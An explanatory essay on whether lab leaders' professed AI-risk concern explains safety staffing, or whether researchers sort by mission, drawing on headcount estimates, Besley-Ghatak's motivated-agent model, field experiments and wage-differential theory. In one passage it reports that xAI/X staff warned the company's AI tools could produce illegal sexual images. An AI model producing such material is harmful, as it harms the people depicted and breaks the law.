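# How alignment researchers choose between AI labs, and what their choices do to the link between leaders' risk beliefs and safety staffing

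## The link to be explained, and how safety staff are counted

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or pursuing aims that nobody wanted them to have. Alignment research is the branch that deals with a system's aims. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, known as labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta. Several leaders of these labs have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, and they employ people to prevent one.

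Observers often claim that the more a leader worries about AI risk, the more safety researchers the lab employs, and that the worry causes the hiring. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog analysis of what the labs publish, describes how people in the AI safety community generally believe the labs rank. In this ranking, Anthropic devotes the most resources to making AI go well. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines (a start-up founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati) come next and are roughly level, followed by Mistral, Meta and xAI, and then by the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also writes about the dangers at greater length than any other lab leader, so the top of the ranking looks much like a ranking of leaders by professed concern. Professed concern here means what a leader says in public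 about catastrophic risk from AI, whatever the leader privately believes.

### Two ways to get the same gap

Suppose there are only two labs, Ash and Birch, with 1,000 staff each. Ash's leader warns of catastrophe and Birch's does not. Ash employs 60 safety researchers and Birch employs 20.

One possible explanation for those numbers is that each lab would employ 20 safety researchers for commercial reasons alone, enough to prevent embarrassing product failures. Ash's leader is worried about AI risk, so Ash funds 40 more posts and fills them with physicists, software engineers and new graduates who would otherwise have worked outside AI safety. Together, the two labs now employ 80 safety researchers instead of 40. The 40 extra posts are the *leader effect*, meaning the safety posts that exist because a leader's beliefs led the lab to create and fund them.

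In the other story, 80 people already want to do safety work, and either lab would gladly employ any of them. If applicants ignored leaders' views, 40 would end up at each lab. But 20 of Birch's 40 would rather work for someone who shares their worry, so they go to Ash. The count is again 60 against 20, but the total was already 80 before anyone moved. This is *sorting*, in which workers with different values end up at different employers because of those values. Moving only 20 people opens a gap of 40 because each move takes one person from Birch and adds one to Ash.

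Someone who compares the two labs on a single day sees 60 and 20 and cannot tell which story is true. The stories differ in what happens if Ash replaces its leader with an indifferent one. In the commercial story, 40 posts disappear, whereas in the sorting story, 20 people move back to Birch and the total amount of safety work stays the same. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to get more safety research done by persuading a chief executive to worry, or by sending money and talent to the lab whose chief executive already does.

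Real labs will mix the two, which are harder to separate than the example suggests. The 20 who moved to Ash could stay only because Ash was willing to pay them. If it was willing only because its leader worried, then part of what looks like sorting is due to the leader effect.

There are other possible explanations besides these two. The founders of several labs came from the same small circle of people who worried about AI early. ChatGPT's success after November 2022 may have alarmed leaders and increased safety budgets at the same time. Safety staff, once hired, may also push their leaders to talk about risk.

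### How little the leaders differ in what they say

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed it. Two months earlier Musk had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Meta is the clear exception among the large American labs. Its leaders did not sign the statement, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the extinction argument.

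The leaders' public positions have stayed close since. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and both Altman and Musk backed the call, according to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026). Altman also matched an Anthropic pledge on outside auditors, while Musk's statement of support was three words long. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe the chief executives of frontier companies as appealing for a slowdown more or less together, and say these appeals contributed to a surge of public attention to AI risk.

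This is a problem for the common claim. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have all publicly endorsed the extinction worry, so that endorsement cannot explain why their labs differ in staffing. The explanation must lie elsewhere, or in finer differences in what they profess. Leaders differ in how likely they say a catastrophe is and how soon it might come, in how much they say about how it would happen and what their own lab would do about it, and in whether they have ever lost anything by saying so. The contrast between Altman's pledge and Musk's three words is an example of these finer differences.

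None of these finer differences has an agreed scale, though, which makes it easy to argue in a circle. People who want to know whether a leader's concern is sincere tend to look at what the lab spends on safety, including how many safety staff it employs. If they rate Amodei's concern as highly credible partly because Anthropic has a large safety staff, then the finding that credible concern goes with large safety staffs is true by construction. A fair test would have to grade the leaders' words without looking at the staffing.

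### The counts

The other half of the claim needs a count of safety staff at each lab, and good counts are scarce. The best-known recent attempt is *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson called the tally behind this "a rough estimate" and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems.

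The totals circulate mostly second-hand. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, reports that about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. It adds that Olson did not define "safety" or disclose how she counted, and it cites about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those two figures belong to the same tally as the 373, which is not certain, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 safety staff combined. OpenAI would then have the most safety staff of the four, and the common ranking would be wrong about which lab comes first.

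An estimate from the previous autumn suggests the opposite. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) tried to count the whole field, including universities and non-profits, and estimated roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. It counted 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 on a new safety team at Meta, together about 15% of the technical field. It counted 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, more than at any of the four companies. In governance, it counted 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and had no entry for Anthropic. xAI appears in neither list.

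The best evidence for xAI is a Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. It reports, citing two people with knowledge of the company, that xAI's safety team had two or three members through most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals.

| Lab | Technical safety staff, 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) | Governance staff, 2025 (same estimate) | Other figures |
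|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | no entry | none separately |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | none separately |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | about 200 (Mentat); "dozens" on major harms (The Washington Post) |
| Meta | 5 | no entry | none |
| xAI | no entry | no entry | two or three (The Washington Post) |

Readers of the field-size estimate objected that its figures for the labs were too low. One wrote that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. Another asked how Anthropic and Google DeepMind could have so few. In reply, the author described looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, counting the teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and then making "an intuitive guess". The author accepted that fast growth at both labs might have made the numbers out of date, and that the count leaves out staff who work on safety only part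 of the time.

A third commenter suggested that the 2025 figures were probably too low by 50 to 100%. The new estimate had raised the figures for past years well above those in a 2022 version, and the commenter projected that pattern forward, on the assumption that each update counts safety staff whom the previous one missed. A change in the model weakens this inference. The new version credits each organisation with its present size for every year since its founding, which alone would raise the old figures even if the 2022 version had missed nobody.

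A large gap remains even if the commenter was right and every figure in the estimate should be doubled. The estimate has 105 technical and governance staff at the four labs in Olson's column, so doubling gives 210, still far short of 373. For OpenAI alone, doubling turns 25 into 50, against a reported 200. Hiring may account for some of the difference, but the two tallies are only about six months apart, and a fourfold gap after a generous correction suggests that the people counting had different jobs in mind.

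### What counts as safety work

At least five kinds of work at the labs are called safety. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out how it produces its outputs. Red-teamers attack a model before release to see what harm they can get it to do. Staff on misuse safeguards build the filters, monitoring and account rules that stop customers from using a model for harms such as cyberattacks or child abuse images. Policy staff work on regulation, the lab's own rules for release, and relations with governments. Someone worried mainly about extinction might count the alignment and interpretability researchers as safety staff and be doubtful about the rest, while a regulator worried about this year's harms would probably start with the safeguards staff.

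The order of the labs depends on which staff are counted. In the 2025 estimate, Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by 40 to 30 on technical research staff alone, but the two are level at 40 if governance staff are included. If the commenter's figure for Google DeepMind's technical team is right, Anthropic has no lead even on technical staff alone. The estimate also labels Anthropic's whole entry as interpretability, so a reader who regards interpretability as ordinary science rather than safety work would have no figure for Anthropic. This happens only because the estimate gives each organisation a single label.

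OpenAI is the clearest example of the problem, because there are three different figures for its safety staff. The figure is 15 if we count only people doing technical research on a recognisable safety team, dozens if we count people working to prevent major harms, and about 200 under a third definition, which is unclear. All three could be correct. The last probably includes many people doing safeguards and product work, since it is hard to see where else so many would come from.

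The Washington Post's figure for xAI is narrow in the same way. It covers the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. The newspaper separately describes safety teams at X, the social network that became part of the same company in 2025. Members of those teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. Including content safety would raise the count for Musk's company above two or three people, but it would be odd to treat the extra staff as a sign that Musk worries about extinction.

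Safety headcount here means the number of people whose main job is safety work under a stated definition, so it also depends on how a lab is organised. A lab that gathers its safety work into one department will have a higher count than one that spreads the same hours across its product and training teams. Google DeepMind's count is also hard to compare with OpenAI's, because Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger company, and other parts of Google can do some of the policy and abuse-prevention work that OpenAI must staff for itself.

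*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead of people, which avoids relying on job titles but introduces a different bias. Labs don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable, so safety looks like a larger part of their research than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research.

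### Headcount and share

Even with an agreed definition of safety staff, ranking labs by number of safety staff can give the opposite order from ranking them by safety staff's share of all employees. For example, a lab with 200 safety researchers among 4,000 employees has more safety staff than a lab with 120 among 1,500, but a smaller share (5% compared with 8%).

Safety staff's share of headcount has also become hard to interpret because the labs are growing fast, and much of the growth is in sales. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration filing. A safety team that tripled over those 21 months would have lost almost half its share. The research organisation Epoch AI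 examined the labs' job openings and found that sales and related jobs, many of them technical posts helping customers use AI, had risen within about a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Such hiring can lower the safety share even if a leader's views on extinction haven't changed.

Dividing the number of safety staff by the number of research staff keeps salespeople out of the comparison, but it requires a definition of research staff, which can also be disputed. Headcount measures the effect of leaders' beliefs more directly, because that effect consists of posts. But big labs have more of every kind of employee, so share is a better measure of how a lab weighs safety against its other business.

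### Whether the link holds

The available counts support only a rough link between leaders' risk beliefs and safety staffing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose leaders all signed the 2023 statement, each have a safety staff of some size, while Meta, whose leaders did not sign, had five people on its dedicated team in 2025. xAI is an exception, with leadership that is loudly concerned about risk but almost no safety staff.

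There is much less evidence for the stronger version of the claim, that Anthropic employs more safety researchers than OpenAI because Amodei worries more than Altman. The 2025 estimate gives Anthropic more safety researchers, and also a larger share of staff working on safety, since OpenAI was then the larger company. The figures attached to Olson's column point the other way on headcount. They don't settle the share, because nobody has said how the remaining 170 people divide between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Counts for OpenAI alone range from 15 to about 200, a thirteenfold difference, while the 2025 estimate puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by less than three to one. With errors that large and five labs to compare, the order among the three signatories could easily be a result of who did the counting.

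## Why workers who share a mission end up with the same employers

Sorting can have shaped those counts only if researchers care whom they work for and choose jobs accordingly. Economists have long studied such preferences among teachers, doctors, charity workers and civil servants, who often want the work to succeed for its own sake. The standard model comes from Besley and Ghatak's 2005 paper *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, which asks how an organisation with a mission should pay people who believe in it, and which people it will end up employing. They define a motivated agent as someone who gains something besides pay when a mission they share succeeds.

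### How belief in a mission replaces a bonus

The model starts with one employer, one worker and one project, which either succeeds or fails. The worker decides how hard to work. Besley and Ghatak measure effort, written e, by the chance of success it produces, so an effort of 0.45 gives a 45% chance. The model subtracts e²/2 from the worker's payoff for this effort, so each equal increase in effort is harder than the last. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 subtracts 0.015, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 subtracts 0.085.

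Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, where θ is the nonmonetary benefit the worker gets from progress on a cause they believe in. θ is high if the worker and employer share a mission, lower if their missions differ, and zero if the worker cares only about pay or the employer only about profit.

The employer sees whether the project succeeds but not how much effort the worker puts in, so the contract can only reward success. It consists of a fixed wage, w, and a bonus, b, which the worker gets if the project succeeds. The fixed wage cannot go below a floor, because the worker has no savings and needs something to live on if the project fails. Without this floor, the employer could promise the worker the whole of π as a bonus and charge a fee for the job. The worker would then put in the effort that is best for the two of them together, which is π + θ. A worker with no money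 cannot pay the fee, so the employer accepts less effort to keep part of the gain.

The worker expects a payoff of e(b + θ) + w − e²/2. A small increase in effort adds b + θ per unit to the expected benefit and e per unit to the burden of effort, so the worker chooses e = b + θ. Conviction worth 0.1 therefore produces as much effort as a bonus of 0.1, but the employer pays only for the bonus.

The employer expects (π − b)(b + θ) − w. A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer less of the gain. These two effects balance where π − θ − 2b = 0, which gives:

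b = (π − θ)/2 and e = (π + θ)/2

Besley and Ghatak reach the same formulas when θ is below π and the worker has no good alternative. If the worker cares about success at least as much as the employer does, the worker gets no bonus and works at e = θ. If another job offers a total payoff of u, the employer may have to raise the bonus until this job is also worth u. The formulas then become b = √(2(u − w)) − θ and e = √(2(u − w)), so effort depends only on the outside offer, and a stronger belief in the mission lowers the bonus by the same amount that it raises θ. AI researchers have excellent outside offers, so a shared mission may have less effect on how hard they work than on pay differences between employers.

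### Why like ends up with like

Two invented labs, Ash and Birch, each have one safety post. Ash's mission is to prevent AI catastrophes, and Birch's is to make dependable products. Success is worth 0.6 to either lab. Two equally able researchers, Ines and Tomas, share the missions of Ash and Birch respectively. Each gains 0.3 from success at the lab whose mission they share and 0.1 from success at the other. For simplicity, the wage floor is zero and neither researcher has an outside offer.

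| | Researcher shares the lab's mission | Researcher does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Effort (chance of success) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Lab's expected gain, after pay | 0.2025 | 0.1225 |
| Researcher's expected gain, after the cost of effort | 0.101 | 0.061 |

A lab that hires someone who shares its mission offers a smaller bonus and still has a better chance of success.

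Suppose Ines and Tomas start out mismatched, with Ines at Birch and Tomas at Ash. Ash then offers Ines a bonus of 0.15, less than the 0.25 Birch pays her. Her expected gain would still rise from 0.061 to 0.101, because she cares more about Ash's work. Ash's gain would also rise, from 0.1225 to 0.2025. Ines and Ash both want the switch, so the original arrangement cannot last.

Once Ines is at Ash and Tomas at Birch, nobody has a reason to move. Birch would have to offer Ines a bonus of 0.35 to make her as well off as she is at Ash. It would then expect to gain 0.1125 from her, compared with 0.2025 from Tomas. Economists call this arrangement a stable matching, meaning that no employer and worker could agree on a contract that leaves both better off.

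Besley and Ghatak prove that every stable matching in their model pairs workers with employers who share their mission. In the two-lab case, suppose the mismatched pairs of Ines at Birch and Tomas at Ash were stable. Ash would prefer Ines at equal cost, so it would keep Tomas only if Ines cost more to satisfy. But Birch would prefer Tomas at equal cost, so it would keep Ines only if Tomas cost more. Each researcher would have to cost more than the other, which is impossible.

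Competition for scarce researchers changes their terms but not where they work. If Birch had an empty post and would spend its entire gain to fill it, it could offer Ines a bonus of 0.6, making the job worth 0.245 to her. Ash can offer Ines the same value with a bonus of 0.4 and still keep 0.14. Ines therefore stays at Ash, where her effort is 0.7, the same as it would have been at Birch.

The proof relies on generous assumptions: each mission has as many employers as workers, moving is free, and everyone can see what everyone else cares about, unlike in models where employers have to find out who is motivated.

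A larger problem for explaining safety staffing is that each employer in the model hires exactly one worker, so the model can explain who works where but not how many people each lab employs. Sorting changes headcounts only if labs open more posts when suitable people are easy to find. One way to add this is to give each post a fixed cost of 0.15 for computing power and overheads, although Besley and Ghatak assume that every pairing covers its costs. A lab would then gain 0.0525 from a researcher who shares its mission and lose 0.0275 on one who does not. Two leaders who valued safety equally would fund different numbers of posts if only one of them attracted believers. A more worried leader has a higher π, which also makes a post more worth funding. The lab's expected gain before fixed costs is (π + θ)²/4, which depends only on the sum of the leader's concern (π) and the researcher's conviction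 (θ), so we cannot separate their effects by counting posts.

### When everyone prefers the same employer

Ash and Birch are equally good labs with different aims. *Sorting with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2006) instead studies what happens when everyone agrees that some employers are better, using schools as its example. All teachers would rather work at the good schools, and all schools would rather have the good teachers. The best schools get good teachers, and the weaker schools compete for the remaining teachers by paying bonuses. The best schools may not need to pay bonuses because good teachers already want to work there.

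Besley and Ghatak compare this outcome with one where an official assigns teachers to schools at random. Free choice raises average effort and pay but widens the gaps between schools. A weak school with weak teachers does no worse than before. When schools differ only in mission, as Ash and Birch do, sorting is both more efficient and more equal than random assignment.

Safety researchers probably sort in both ways. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists misusing AI may suit a different lab from someone who worries about AI pursuing its own aims. But nearly all researchers would like strong models to study, plenty of computing power and managers who listen. If most of them also accept the usual ranking of the labs, the lab at the top can choose the most committed applicants without paying extra, while labs further down have to pay more to hire the same people. This difference in commitment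 would not show up in a count of each lab's safety staff.

### What the mission is at an AI lab

Besley and Ghatak define a mission as whatever makes people value a project's success beyond the money they receive. It can be the organisation's purpose, its way of working, or the character of the person in charge. For a safety researcher, it would include the lab's aims, the freedom to choose problems and publish awkward findings, and some influence over whether the lab releases a model. A leader's professed concern about AI risk can also be part of the mission, because the leader's character counts.

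*What drives motivated agents* describes an experiment that tried to separate people's desire to work for the right cause from their desire to work for an employer who had also chosen that cause. Participants cared mostly about whether the employer shared their mission. If careers work the same way, a leader worried about AI risk would attract researchers who share that worry, even if an indifferent leader offered identical work.

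A lab can promise researchers freedom and influence in a contract, but it can't promise them a leader's beliefs. Besley and Ghatak model a negotiable mission as a point on a line, with the employer's ideal at one point and the worker's at another. Each side loses more as the mission moves away from its own ideal. Because the employer's payoff depends on π + θ, the two sides' combined payoff from the project's success, an employer who can commit to a mission does best by choosing the midpoint. It gives up some of what it wanted but gets more effort for a smaller bonus. A leader with no fear of extinction could therefore still attract safety researchers by promising them computing power or a say over releases and keeping the promise. Keeping it is the hard part, and Besley and Ghatak note that motivated people are difficult to recruit if they expect the employer to divert the mission later,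 which they see as an argument for trustees who protect it.

The bonus is the part of the model that fits safety research worst. A lab can pay for success only if someone can observe it, and much safety research tries to prevent disasters that may be years away or may never have been coming. If a lab cannot reward success at all, b is zero and effort is just θ. In the example, the lab would then gain 0.18 from a researcher who shares its mission and 0.06 from one who does not, a ratio of three to one, compared with less than two to one when it can pay bonuses. So labs have more reason to look for people who share their mission when output is hard to measure.

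A field experiment in Pakistan supports this reasoning. Khan (2025), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, reports that training meant to strengthen community health workers' sense of mission improved their work and the health of local children. According to an earlier version of the study, Khan randomly gave some workers across 710 communities the training, some a payment linked to home visits, and some both. The payment improved only the home visits, while the training also improved tasks with no payment attached. The training's effect also complicates the case for sorting, because it means θ can change after hiring. A worried leader might end up with committed researchers by persuading existing staff.

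Labs give staff equity, which rewards them for the company's commercial success. In the model, the bonus and the worker's conviction encourage the same behavior. At a lab, equity and conviction can conflict, because a researcher whose findings delay a release may lose money by reporting them.

Some researchers also choose a lab because they distrust it. They may care most about changing what the lab does, and one more safety researcher probably changes more at a lab with three than at a lab with a hundred. In the model, a worker gains from the employer's success, so anyone who thinks that success is dangerous should stay away. Researchers who join to change the lab go against this pattern and make the labs' staffs more alike.

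### Experiments on mission and effort

The effect of a shared mission is hard to measure in ordinary workplaces because the people who care about the mission have usually already chosen their employer. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by assigning people to missions at random. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, they surveyed students' political views. About two weeks later, they began bringing 207 students into a laboratory to stuff and address letters for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, using the addresses of independent voters in a contested Ohio county. Every student got $20 for 15 minutes' work, and about half got an extra 50 cents or a dollar per letter. All of them had first stuffed letters for their college, which gave a measure of how fast they worked.

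Students working for the candidate they supported (matched) completed 15.6 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.1 completed by those working for the opponent (mismatched). Most of the gap came from refusals, as about a third of the mismatched students completed no letters, compared with one of the 104 matched students. Among students who did some work, the matched ones completed 19% more. Payment per letter raised output by 13% among matched students and by 86% among mismatched ones, which fits the prediction that money and conviction can substitute for each other.

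Carpenter and Gong also examined whether a good match raises output more than a bad match lowers it. They compared matched and mismatched students with students who had declined to give either candidate any of a possible $100 prize, and who presumably cared less about the election. Matched students produced 27% more than this group, and mismatched students produced 43% less. This comparison is weaker than the main one because how much students cared about the election was not randomly assigned.

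The refusals are the most useful result for understanding sorting, because in a real labour market a student who won't stuff one envelope for the other side would never have taken the job. The experiment therefore suggests that a mission affects which jobs people accept more than how hard they work once hired. But elections are an extreme case, since helping one side directly hurts the other. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a mismatched worker is at worst indifferent to the mission. A safety researcher who thinks a lab is hastening a disaster resembles the Romney supporter writing to voters for Obama, but one who merely finds the lab too commercial does not.

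Experiments with charities have found smaller effects. Carpenter and Gong cite two in which people did data entry to benefit a charity they chose, and output was 10% to 20% higher. In two others they cite, participants picked a level of effort instead of doing real work, and the increases were 27% and 32%. The 32% increase comes from an experiment with employees of a humanitarian non-profit. In a later version, Gerhards (2013) reports in *Incentives for Motivated Agents* that a mission match raised effort at every rate of pay.

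Two other studies give reasons to doubt that the match matters so much. In *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, people worked harder when their effort produced a donation, whether they or another participant had chosen the charity. If any good cause motivates researchers equally well, they have less reason to be choosy about labs. In *Love the Job... or the Patient?*, a study of motivation in health care, Banuri, Keefer and de Walque found that liking the task produced significantly more effort than caring about the mission. When people liked the task enough, the mission did not increase their effort further. Many interpretability researchers love working out what goes on inside a model, and they might work just as happily for a leader who never mentioned extinction, provided the models and computing power were good.

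The best evidence from real jobs comes from the US government, where the mission changes whenever a president from the other party takes office. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) linked federal personnel records to voter registrations and followed more than 15,000 officials who manage government contracts. Cost overruns on the same official's contracts were higher under presidents of the other party than under presidents of the official's own party, by about 1% of the contract's initial value, or 6% of the average overrun. The effect is real but much smaller than 72%, as one would expect among people who have all chosen to stay in the job.

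Spenkuch and colleagues also found that the share of Democrats in the career civil service stayed almost constant whoever was president, so disliking the new mission didn't drive many people out. Civil servants have secure jobs, and there is only one federal government to work for. Safety researchers can take the same skills to several rival labs, so disliking a lab's mission should lead more of them to leave.

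### How matching can make an employer resist change

Besley and Ghatak warn that an organisation full of people who share its mission may resist useful changes. An ordinary profit-seeking firm adopts any change that raises its own gain, π. An employer with motivated staff benefits only if π + θ rises, where θ is the worker's gain. Suppose a reform would raise Ash's gain from success from 0.6 to 0.7 but reduce Ines's from 0.3 to 0.1. Ash's expected gain after pay would fall from 0.2025 to 0.16, so Ash would reject the reform.

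Besley and Ghatak have slow-moving bureaucracies in mind, but at an AI lab, staff resistance to change could be good or bad. Safety researchers who would lose motivation if the lab loosened its release rules make it harder for the lab to do so, and some of them probably joined to have that effect. They could just as easily hold up a good decision, such as closing a research programme they believe in but that has stopped producing results.

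By the same logic, replacing a leader with one who has a different mission lowers productivity until people have moved to employers who suit them. In the earlier example, 20 researchers left Ash for Birch when an indifferent leader took over. Few would leave immediately. For a while Ash would still have 60 safety researchers, but some would work less hard, so the headcount would overstate how much safety work they were doing.

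### One researcher's reasons

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, writing about whether AI might seize power. He left at the end of October 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives his reasons for and against the move. This is one person's account, and people who join a lab mainly for the money are less likely to write one. Carlsmith also showed the essay to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it.

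Part of the account fits the model well. Carlsmith was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some rival labs, because he thought better of its approach to safety and found the company closer to his own values. Before joining, he agreed with the company that he needs approval only for writing about his work there and can otherwise publish freely in his own name. He would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. This arrangement is close to the compromise mission in Besley and Ghatak's sketch, since the company gave up some control over what he says and got an employee who cared about being able to speak freely.

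But the match is far from complete. Carlsmith believes he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He writes that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence given what we know now. One reader commented that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

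This is consistent with the model, because researchers can end up at a lab they disagree with if the other labs suit them less. But worried staff are therefore weak evidence of a worried leader, since a lab can attract the most worried people in the field just by being less objectionable to them than its rivals.

The model fits less well with how Carlsmith weighs the decision. He leans towards thinking that Anthropic does more good than harm, but says this doesn't settle whether he should work there. For that, he gives more weight to the difference his own work would make. He knows people concerned about safety who work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there. In the model, θ depends on whose project succeeds, and no term represents the difference an individual worker makes. Carlsmith's choice also depended on a specific job, since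 he thought work on Claude's guiding document was notably better for him at Anthropic than elsewhere. Anthropic had to create that job before it could attract him. It may have done so partly because its leaders were worried and partly because it needed a well-behaved product to sell.

Motivated agents also care about pay. When a reader asked why someone with influence over safety should hold shares in the company, Carlsmith acknowledged in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that a decision in favour of safety could cost shareholders a lot. He said he would take the equity for now and keep the question open. He gave weight to what he could donate, but also to security, freedom and his family.

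Carlsmith also takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's safety talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. He joined anyway, and counts having more colleagues with a similar focus as one of the benefits. In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers care about their employer but not their co-workers. If real researchers care about both, each arrival makes the lab more attractive to the next person. A small early difference in how worried two leaders are could then grow into a large difference between their safety staffs, even if neither leader's level of worry changes.

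Carlsmith's move also shows why it matters where recruits come from. Unlike the researchers who left Birch for Ash, he came from a funder, so Anthropic gained a person without a rival losing one. The total number of people working on AI risk did not change, because he was already working on it.

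## What researchers give up, or gain, in pay

Researchers who care about a lab's mission should be willing to work there for less money, so sorting between labs should show up in pay. Economists call a pay difference that offsets a pleasant or unpleasant feature of a job a compensating wage differential. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who observed that public hangmen earned higher wages because their work was so unpleasant. The standard modern treatment is Sherwin Rosen's *The theory of equalizing differences* (1987), and Williams (2015) explains it step by step in *Equalizing wage differentials*.

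Rosen treats a worker as selling labour and buying the job's other features at the same time, with the wage as the net result. In Rosen's example, some factory jobs are clean and others are dirty. Workers differ in how much extra pay would make a dirty job as good to them as a clean one, but the market has a single pay gap between the two kinds of job. Workers who need less than that gap take the dirty jobs, and the rest take the clean ones.

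The same reasoning applies to a lab with a mission. Let m be the amount of yearly pay that a researcher would give up to work there instead of at another lab. The researcher takes the job if:

pay at the mission lab + m > pay elsewhere

For a researcher to choose the mission lab, m has to be larger than the gap between pay elsewhere and pay at that lab. The gap is the same for all researchers of equal ability, but m varies from person to person and is negative for someone who thinks the mission is silly or the lab dangerous.

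### Ten researchers and one pay gap

Suppose ten equally able researchers could each earn $600,000 a year at other labs. The values they put on working for the mission lab are $300,000, $240,000, $190,000, $150,000, $120,000, $90,000, $60,000, $30,000, zero and minus $60,000, an average of $112,000. The mission lab pays all its researchers the same salary, the lowest that will fill its posts.

| Posts at the mission lab | Pay at the mission lab | Compared with pay elsewhere | Average value of the mission to those hired |
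|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $360,000 | $240,000 lower | $270,000 |
| 5 | $480,000 | $120,000 lower | $200,000 |
| 8 | $570,000 | $30,000 lower | $147,500 |
| 10 | $660,000 | $60,000 higher | $112,000 |

With two posts, the lab needs only the two most committed researchers, and it can cut pay until the second is about to leave. With five posts, it has to satisfy the fifth researcher, who would give up only $120,000 to work there. That researcher is the marginal worker, the one who is indifferent between the two employers at the pay on offer. The pay gap between the lab and its rivals always equals the marginal worker's m. With ten posts, the marginal worker dislikes the mission, so the lab has to pay more than its rivals, even though eight of its ten researchers would have accepted less than the rivals pay.

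The researchers' convictions are the same in every row, so most of the staff may feel strongly about the mission even if the pay gap is small or runs in the wrong direction. The gap would be a reliable measure of the average value researchers place on the mission only if everyone felt the same. If all ten researchers valued the mission at $112,000, the gap would be $112,000 however many posts there were.

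Researchers above the margin get more than they need to stay, and economists call the excess a rent. When a lab has five posts, the most committed researcher earns $480,000 and values the mission at $300,000, so a rival would have to offer more than $780,000 to hire her. The least committed of the five would leave for anything above $600,000. A rival that raises its offers will therefore hire the least committed people first, which raises the average commitment of those who remain.

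The example also shows how much a leader's credibility can be worth in salaries. Suppose a less convincing leader takes over the lab with five posts, and m, the value each researcher places on the mission, falls by half. Only the first two researchers now value the mission at $120,000 or more, so the other three leave unless the lab raises pay. To keep all five, it has to pay each of them $540,000 instead of $480,000, which adds $300,000 a year in total.

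Employers make a similar calculation. In Rosen's model, a factory owner cleans up the workplace if doing so costs less per worker than the extra wages needed to attract people to dirty work. A leader who is worried about AI risk gives up less by letting safety researchers publish awkward findings than an indifferent leader does, because the worried leader wants the findings anyway. The most committed researchers should therefore end up at the labs whose leaders give up the least to support the mission.

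Growth should shrink any pay discount, because a lab growing as fast as Anthropic probably has to hire less committed people. But most of its new staff don't work on safety, and the number of researchers worried about AI risk has also grown. If that number rises as fast as the number of posts, the last person hired can be just as committed as before.

### Why simple comparisons of pay go wrong

Rosen's model assumes equally able workers, but real workers differ in ability. In a passage that Healthcare Economist quotes, Rosen argues that workers who can earn more give up some of that pay for better working conditions. Jobs with good conditions then go to people who would earn a lot anywhere, so those jobs look well paid. A comparison that leaves out ability therefore understates how much pay workers give up for good conditions, or wrongly shows them gaining pay.

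Early studies had this problem. In a 1977 paper, Robert Lucas combined data on American wages with descriptions of thousands of occupations. According to Williams, repetitive work paid more, as the theory predicts, but jobs requiring physical strength generally paid less. Lucas suspected that desk workers had some skill the data did not measure. In a 1980 review, Charles Brown found clear support for the theory in some studies and "an uncomfortable number of exceptions".

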